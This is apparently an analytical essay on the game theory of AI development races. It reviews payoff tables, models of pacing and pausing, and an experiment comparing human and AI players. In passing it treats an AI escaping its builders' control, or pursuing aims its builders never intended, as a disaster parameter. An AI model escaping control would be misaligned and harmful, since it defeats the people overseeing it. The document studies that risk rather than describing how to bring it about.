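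| *q* = 5% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −14; B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5; B: −14 | A: −4.5; B: −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

With the same payoffs and a *q* of 20 per cent, the game is a stag hunt.

| *q* = 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
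| **A pauses** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −26; B: −10 |
| **A races** | A: −10; B: −26 | A: −18; B: −18 |

Racing alone is now worse for A than a shared pause, so A should pause if B does. If B races, A should still race, because its payoff is −18 if it races and −26 if it pauses.

So far, only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Suppose instead that the loser also switches on its AI, which is just as dangerous. If both race, the chance that at least one AI escapes control is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent, and each developer's expected payoff is −32.4. The other three cells stay the same.

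| *q* = 20%, both AIs dangerous | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −26; B: −10 |
| **A races** | A: −10; B: −26 | A: −32.4; B: −32.4 |

Pausing is now best whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who puts the chance of disaster below 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, it is a stag hunt if only the winner's AI is dangerous. If the loser's AI is equally dangerous, the stag hunt becomes a harmony game at about 11 per cent. If the loser has only an even chance of switching its AI on, that change happens at 22 per cent.

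The post mostly sets harmony aside because it assumes that the first superintelligence will stop or defeat any later one. That assumption fits a sudden takeoff, but if developers stay a few months apart, as they are now, several dangerous systems could be running at once, and the third table fits better.

### How much danger makes a pause worthwhile

Racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile when the expected loss from a disaster outweighs the expected gain from winning. If *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the size of the loss from a disaster, the two are equal at

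*q* = *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula can also show what the highest risk someone says they would accept implies about their values. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million. That limit makes sense only if destroying the Earth was about 330,000 times as bad as getting the bomb was good. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the chance so precisely. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers calculated because they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

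The post quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has paused has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that the case for a pause fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". Under the formula, a 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good.

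The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more A has to trust B. In the stag hunt table, where losing is worth −10, pausing is the better bet only if A is more than 44 per cent sure that B will pause too. If losing were worth −30, A would have to be more than 62 per cent sure.

The required confidence also depends on the danger. With the original payoffs, it is 81 per cent when *q* is 12 per cent, but only 11 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent. Two governments just over the threshold would both like a shared pause, but each would need to be nearly certain that the other would keep to it. Ash's worry that a rival would build in secret is therefore a good reason to insist on checks.

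One reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm from a disaster, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe. The reader also pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. For a leader who cared only about that, the threshold could be as high as the 97 per cent that Bostrom calculated from life expectancies. The author replied that government leaders mostly ignore life extension, though the heads of AI companies might not.

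If losing is less bad than winning is good, the two sides may be in what game theorists call deadlock, where both would rather race than share a pause. Suppose losing does a side no harm as long as the winner's AI is safe, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Deadlock then occurs when *q* is below about 5 per cent. Verification would not help in this case, because neither side wants the agreement.

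### Arguments about the real payoffs

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". He thought any government worried enough about AI to sign one would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He also thought either side could break out of an agreement too easily, and that fear of the other doing so might be enough to restart the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

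Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a payoff table that represents the view of people who favour racing. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After describing the dangers of a race, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. This makes a race worse for both sides, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0).

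Their case against racing therefore needs other support, part of which is that each side can influence the other. Suppose B will certainly race if A does. In the original table, A should pause if doing so gives at least a 67 per cent chance that B will pause too. In the revised table, 33 per cent is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they show why the extra danger matters even though both tables describe the same type of game. A can influence B this way only if B sees what A does before choosing, which is more likely when developers deal with each other repeatedly.

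Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that racing alone is worth 4. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country that has today's AI, but not one that is only a step behind. A rival could stay that close by stealing the leader's model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and stopping a determined major state takes level five. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If these possibilities bring the value of racing alone below 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

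Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance, but leave this out of their table. If including it pushed the payoff for racing together below 0, while racing alone was still worth 4, the result would be the game of chicken, which neither camp describes. Each side would race only if it expected the other to pause, so each would want to convince the other that it would never stop. A government's promises to win would therefore reveal little about what it would do.

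*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues for pausing on purely selfish grounds and presents the ideas behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* for general readers. Its central point is that the prisoner's dilemma argument depends on an unstated assumption that losing control of a superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. Unlike a missile, which mainly threatens the enemy, an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its builder just as much. A state that considers losing control worse than losing the race may therefore want to pause.

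The essay also rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project, in which the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany. The scientists understood how their weapon worked, and a bomb that worked as designed was dangerous only to its target. A superintelligence could work extremely well and still pursue aims its builder never intended. Polborn's lithium example suggests that weapon designers understood their bombs less well than this implies, but a superintelligence could still endanger its own builder in a way that a bomb working as designed would not.

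According to the essay, pausing is not yet in the great powers' interest, because current spending and rhetoric suggest that both still expect to gain by racing. The essay argues that leaders are moving towards a pause, and cites open letters, new safety institutes and opinion polls. In one 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI could threaten humanity. The poll is decent evidence of public concern but weak evidence of what the few people who would decide on a pause think.

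### Why recklessness can survive the fear of ruin

In the tables above, a developer either races or pauses. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the player with the most powerful technology is the most likely to win.

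Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium in this model. A single player that became more careful would be less likely to win, and the others would keep the danger just as high. A safer equilibrium can also exist, depending on how much a small advantage helps.

Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −10. Two players have equally loose restrictions and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so each can expect 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.55. One of them then loosens its restrictions very slightly, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 10.1 per cent. If that edge guarantees victory, it can now expect 0.899 − 1.01, or −0.11. The other player then has the same reason to go slightly further. Each step makes sense for the player that takes it, but together the steps lead to maximum recklessness, even though a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning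 is good.

If a small edge matters less, the players can stop sooner. In Polborn's example, the danger rises in proportion to looseness. With two players and the same payoffs, the lowest risk of catastrophe they can sustain is 7 per cent if a player with 10 per cent stronger technology wins 57 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent if that player wins 95 per cent of the time.

Polborn finds that all the players end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that values victory most. He also finds that two players are the most dangerous number, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to beat several rivals at once. This seems to conflict with his later work with Bueno de Mesquita and others, which found that more firms mean more danger. In the later model, though, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, whereas in the earlier one being careful only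 reduces the chance of winning.

Developers can also keep racing despite their fear of disaster in the suicide region, where both deploy at an expected loss. The equations in Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) show how large this region can be. For example, a developer might have to spend 1 to deploy an AGI that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and winning the prize, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs both sides 100. The loser gets nothing.

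- If the developer leads, it can expect 0.8 × the prize − 20 − 1.
- If its rival leads, it can expect −20.

Leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it is profitable in its own right only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. The suicide region lies between those two values. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to about 251.

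The region becomes even harder to escape when a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, letting the rival lead lowers its expected payoff by 30. The developer would then deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan therefore expects a limited AI accident would not end a race, and might speed it up, unless it led to new rules on liability or sharing.

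Those rules would have to be drastic. With the figures above, the suicide region disappears only if the loser receives at least 49 per cent of the prize, far more than the illustrative windfall clause would pay. Tan also suggests making the leader liable for a disaster. By his equations, if the loser gets nothing, that liability would have to be as large as the whole cost to society, which no company could pay if the disaster were on the scale of human extinction.

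### Why these models disagree

The stag hunt table gives both Tan's result and the post's. Tan compares the −10 that A gets if it races alone with the −26 it gets if B races alone. The difference is 16 however bad a disaster would be, because A faces the same risk of disaster in both cases. The post compares −10 with the 0 that A gets if nobody builds the AI, and that difference depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. The two analyses differ on whether a world where nobody deploys is still achievable. Tan accepts that a leader could safely wait if it knew for certain that its rival was far from being able to deploy.

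Polborn disagrees with the post about the size of the steps. In the table, racing is a single decision that brings all the danger at once. A government deciding whether to start a superintelligence project faces a similar decision. Two companies deciding how many weeks of testing to skip are closer to Polborn's players, since each can take a small extra risk for what may be a large commercial advantage. Both companies could sincerely want to avoid building a superintelligence and still wear down each other's safety standards.

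These models also assume that the players agree about the danger, which real developers do not. Suppose the payoffs are those in the tables, but A puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. A would have preferred a shared pause, but with B racing it gets −26 if it pauses and −18 if it races, so it races too. One developer with a low estimate of the danger is therefore enough to start a race. To predict what a rival will do, a developer has to use the rival's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

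Some of those estimates are public. The post reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that it is "probably non-negligible". The post concludes that, judging by their own estimates, the heads of leading companies should find an agreement with China possible in principle. Amodei and Musk are at or above the threshold for a stag hunt if they think a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

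Yet both men lead companies that are competing hard. They may think that others will race anyway, that their own AI would be safer, or that winning is worth more than the post assumes. Any of these would explain their behaviour, but they lead to different predictions. A developer that races only because it expects others to race would slow down if it saw good evidence that they were slowing down. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of the others' slowdown. A developer can therefore learn more from how a rival responds to a small, visible and reversible slowdown than from the rival's record of racing.

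A developer should also check whether its rival is racing. In an online comment on the KU Leuven essay, one reader argued that China's recent policy documents are mainly about spreading cheap AI models through industry and robotics. A comment is weak evidence, but Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about whether China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American project that races because it assumes China is racing could prompt China to start.

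### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they compete under simple rules. They recruited 471 people online and paired them up, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected total of nine.

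In each round, the players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

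In all, 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe from the second round on, and the points a player could expect over nine rounds if both players stuck to a single choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64.0% |
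| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the same two strategies form a stag hunt. The players hardly responded to this difference and chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group.

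One reason may be that players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves. A single Unsafe move in nine rounds, like the small, tempting step in Polborn's model, was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99 points.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They found no difference. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the results did not support this prediction either.

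The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The higher rate of Unsafe choices in that group is only just statistically significant. South Africans also made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Nationality did not reliably predict choices, but comparing groups recruited at different times gives weaker evidence than comparing people assigned at random.

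The clearest pattern was that players copied each other, though this was not one of the registered predictions. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

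The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each extra step they were ahead. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappears or reverses. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

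Part of the difficulty is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders will include many habitually reckless people even if being ahead makes each person more careful. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random could separate the two effects.

### What AI players add

*Humans Are More Diverse* compared the human players with seven AI language models that each played the same game 60 times. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

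| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost like people by this measure, but its choices followed different rules. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a very weak predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5 reacted much more sharply to the stated risk than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

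Instructions also had a very large effect. The researchers told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious, and others that the executive liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before they played, had made almost no difference.

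A model can also play without properly following the game, so a sensible-looking series of moves is not enough to show that it was weighing the risks. When tested, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but results on the same test were not reported for the seven models in the comparison.

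Neither experiment can measure how likely a real company is to cut corners. The human players were strangers competing for a £2 prize, without boards, regulators, reputations or any way to talk to each other. More importantly, a setback in the experiments hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in Tan's and Polborn's models hits everyone. Players in those models stay reckless because they cannot escape a disaster by being careful.

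Such games are better suited to comparing rules. Researchers could run the same race with a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, or let players promise to choose Safe and see whether they keep their word. A real company's own history is better evidence of what it will do. A developer can check whether a rival shortened its safety tests after competitors released stronger models, and whether it ever lengthened them after competitors delayed a release.

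## Finding when rivals can keep to a slower pace

Developers can respond to each other every few weeks, so they may be able to show restraint even if they would race when choosing only once. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races while its rival pauses keeps the whole gain. If they choose repeatedly, the rival can speed up too once it notices, and the first developer's advantage stops growing. A developer deciding whether to race therefore has to weigh a small lead against the long race that would follow.

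In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that work on AI's risks could keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written the same month, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit could keep to a safe pace without any government making them.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and each sees the other's progress immediately. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

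Neither firm is in danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a system that is too capable for current safety methods stays dangerous until those methods catch up.

Until a disaster happens, firm A earns profit at the rate

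exp(α × A's capability − β × B's capability)

Firm A's progress raises its own profit at rate α, and firm B's progress lowers A's profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profit at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance at speed *g*, which keeps them at the threshold. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

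### When pacing is better for both

Suppose that *r* is 0.2, α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they go at half speed and their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the hazard is constant above the threshold, and that both firms start on it. The value of each strategy, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, is:

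- Both pace: 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.05) = 6.7
- Both race: 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1 + hazard)

The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Above that, both firms do better by pacing. The general condition is

hazard > (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing from full speed to *g*. The discount rate cancels out here, unlike in the break-even loss, because racing brings extra profit and extra danger at the same time. If the hazard instead grows as the firms get further above the threshold, the worst danger comes later, and patient firms have more reason to keep to the slower pace.

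The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the danger to everyone else is large. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, racing is worth 8.3 to each firm and pacing is worth 6.7. Both therefore race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 18 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

### Why seeing the rival matters

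At a hazard of 7 per cent, both firms are better off if both pace. But if each had to choose one speed for ever, without seeing the other's choice, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Hazard 7% a year | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 6.7; B: 6.7 | A: 3.7; B: 8.3 |
| **A races** | A: 8.3; B: 3.7 | A: 5.9; B: 5.9 |

A gets 8.3 by racing only if B keeps pacing forever. If B sees A speed up and immediately does the same, A gains no lead and gets 5.9. A therefore keeps to the slower pace, which is worth 6.7. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can see each other perfectly, pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard level where both firms become better off pacing than racing.

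However, both developers racing is also an equilibrium at that point, so the game has become like a stag hunt. If B is going to race whatever A does, A cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because B's system will pass the threshold anyway. A would get 3.7 by slowing down and 5.9 by racing, so it races too.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a second, higher cutoff:

hazard > (1 − *g*) × α

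In the example, the second cutoff is a hazard of 10 per cent a year. It is higher than the first because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. A firm on the threshold with a small lead can hold its speed at *g* until its rival catches up. Meanwhile, it gives up 10 per cent of profit growth a year but avoids the hazard. The leader does better to wait only if the hazard is above 10 per cent a year. Waiting is then better even if its rival always races, so always racing is no longer the best plan in every situation.

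| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Racing against a rival that never responds | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.3 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 7% | 6.7 | 5.9 | 8.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 6.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would be 2 and 4 per cent. But when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

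Firms can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 7 per cent, two level firms above the threshold prefer to pause only if safety can catch up within about 14 months. If it would take longer, the pause costs too much profit and leaves them in danger for too long, so they keep racing even under the pacing strategy. At a hazard of 12 per cent, they would accept a pause of up to 2.9 years.

### Moving from racing to pacing

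In the middle region, two firms that are already racing would both benefit if they both switched to a slower pace, but neither gains by switching alone. The loss from trying can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that kept to the slower pace until its rival caught up, and then had to race again, would lose about 1.5 per cent of its expected payoff. The leader still races because it knows that the rival will not slow down too.

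If the leader is unsure what the rival will do, a trial pause may be worthwhile. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume the research if the others do not follow. In the example with a 7 per cent hazard, a three-month pause would cost a firm about 5 per cent of its later profits if its rival raced on. If the rival followed at once and both then kept to the slower pace, the firm's expected payoff would rise by 13 per cent. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of the rival cooperating in this way is better than about one in four.

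The hard part is judging whether the rival has also slowed down. Irving says a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies do not usually do. Firms in the model don't face this problem, because they see each other's speed exactly.

### Hidden models

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. The rival sees the system only when it is deployed, which is also when the system starts to earn profit and create danger.

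A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − *g*) × the lag. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is one year, the firm is half a year of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then match its speed but can't close the gap, so the firm that raced keeps earning higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

The formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium in the example.

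| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 7% | 3.2 years |
| 8% | 5.6 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

These lags look long because the rivalry in the example is mild. Suppose that a firm's own progress raised its profit at a rate of 100 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowered it at 90 per cent. Joint growth would still be 10 per cent, and pacing would still become better for both once the hazard reached 5 per cent. But at a hazard of 7 per cent, the longest lag would fall from 3.2 years to about three months. Nobody has measured the hazard or the strength of the rivalry for real companies, so we cannot use the model to judge whether their present lags are short enough.

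The lag between building a model and releasing it may also be growing. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that companies will have less and less reason to release their best systems. A public release takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, which distract from building the next model. It may also provoke a backlash if each release threatens more jobs. And when progress speeds up, the same delay hides a larger difference in capability.

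Patel also thinks that using a model to build its successor is far more dangerous than releasing the model to the public. Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag treats internal models as harmless until deployment, so it leaves out this danger. It also leaves out the possibility that a hidden model could speed up later research, which would make the secret lead larger than (1 − *g*) × the lag.

Companies could shorten the lag without releasing anything to the public. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could report on its unreleased systems. While the company's lead was still small, a rival would then learn that it had sped up.

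### Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what could keep two firms racing when each would pause if the other did.

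In this second model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop after a limited distance. They reach a point where neither would want to go further even if its rival stood still for ever. Either firm can then stop safely, because it knows the other will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop may lose ground for a long time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

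The firms may also suspect each other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection does not always help firms keep an agreement to stop at the same moment. Each firm would prefer to see its rival stop first, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection can therefore make the agreement fail. A larger improvement restores it, because a firm that stops first then loses very little before the other follows.

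### More firms, costs and safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. With ten, each would have to watch nine others, and a single firm that refused to slow down could push the frontier past the safety threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing. In reality, a company that slows down saves money on computers, which makes pacing more attractive than in their model. But a company that has borrowed to build data centres may need fast growth to repay its lenders, which makes pacing less attractive.

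The model's largest omission is probably firms' ability to change *g*. A developer can hire more safety researchers, and if it publishes their results, *g* rises for everyone and both cutoffs fall. But its rival benefits without paying for the research, so each may leave the work to the other. And if Bostrom is right that safety research goes faster with more capable AI, slowing development would also lower *g*, and firms would gain less from pacing than they do in the model.

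### When the finish is close

Reciprocity plays a much smaller role in the 2019 model *To regulate or not*. In this model, 100 developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns the most. Some always develop safely, some always develop unsafely, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, unsafe developers are faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

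Whether rivals can keep to a slower pace depends on how many rounds remain until one developer wins a final prize. In the main example, two developers share 4 points of ordinary income per round, and the prize is worth 10,000 points. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 points per round and matters far more than income. Over a million rounds, it averages 0.01 points per round and hardly matters.

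In a short race, copying an unsafe rival doesn't help. The unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round, and a developer that then matches its speed never catches up, so the unsafe one takes the whole prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this because they respond before any lead opens up. Reciprocity therefore works only if a developer notices its rival speeding up before the lead is large enough to decide the race.

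With unsafe developers working 1.5 times as fast, short races fall into three zones.

| Chance that an unsafe developer suffers a setback | Better on average for the developers | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At the first boundary, 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe development, the extra speed exactly makes up for the risk of losing everything. The second boundary, 1 − 1/(3*s*), is higher because an unsafe developer also wins the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. Regulation helps only in the middle zone. In the top zone developers are careful anyway, and below 33 per cent a safety rule lowers their average earnings. With more than two teams, the middle zone grows because at least one team is more likely to be unsafe and win.

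In a long race, safe developers usually do well. If others rarely find out about unsafe work, developers that reciprocate by copying their rivals do better than those that are always safe, because an unsafe rival cannot exploit them round after round, but always being safe works better when detection is likely. Regulation can also do harm in a long race when the risk of a setback is low, because strict monitoring can keep developers working safely when they would earn more on average by taking the risk.

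All these conclusions about regulation are based only on the developers' earnings. By that standard, speed is worth a 30 per cent chance of a setback. That does not justify accepting a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that also kills people who are not in the race. The more useful finding is that a developer that expects the singularity within a few years has less reason to rely on reciprocity than one that expects decades of ordinary competition.

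### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five things that make it easier for AI companies to keep up their safety work when they compete. The paper uses "cooperation" to mean that each company invests enough in safety, though the companies can still compete on everything else.

Call a company's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. In a stag hunt, it should cooperate when its confidence that the other will do so is above

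(*d* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*)

In the earlier stag hunt between two developers, *a* was 0, *b* was −26, *c* was −10 and *d* was −18, so each developer needs to be at least 44 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. The first condition, high trust, means that their confidence is above this threshold. The other four conditions lower the threshold.

| Condition | Example of a change | Confidence needed |
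|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: cooperating together is worth more | *a* rises from 0 to 10 | 29% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | *b* rises from −26 to −22 | 29% |
| Low advantage: defecting alone gains less | *c* falls from −10 to −20 | 29% |
| Shared downside: defecting together is worse | *d* falls from −18 to −22 | 29% |

With these payoffs, raising the payoff for pausing alone by 4 points has the same effect as raising the payoff for a shared pause by 10. Governments and companies that want a slower pace may therefore achieve more by protecting the first developer to slow down than by praising the benefits of slowing down together.

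A developer can use the five conditions as a checklist:

1. Trust: has the rival done anything costly that it would do only if it meant to slow down? In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A delay is better evidence than a speech if the company chose it and lost something by it.
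2. Shared upside: would both sides still get most of what they want from AI at a slower pace? Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast" if companies slow down. He runs one of the leaders, and a company that is behind may expect less from a slower race.
3. Low exposure: could the developer afford to be wrong about its rival? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If so, American companies could afford a short pause alone but not the long one he thinks they need.
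4. Low advantage: how much would a developer gain by speeding up while its rival held back? Patel expects AI companies to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of today's AI. This condition therefore looks the furthest from being met.
5. Shared downside: do both sides believe that a race could ruin them? Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Their fear makes restraint more likely only if the people who set each company's pace share it.

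These answers can affect one another. If a company sees that its rival trusts it more, it has reason to trust the rival more in return, and the same is true of distrust. Askell and colleagues recommend that rivals open up to each other in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. They also warn that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into something like a single choice. Small steps take time, so rivals have to start while each still has several chances to respond.

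## Choosing a form of collaboration

Collaboration can range from arrangements that don't slow developers down at all to ones in which they give up their separate projects entirely. Stronger forms remove more of the pressure to race, but they require bigger sacrifices and leave a developer worse off if a partner cheats.

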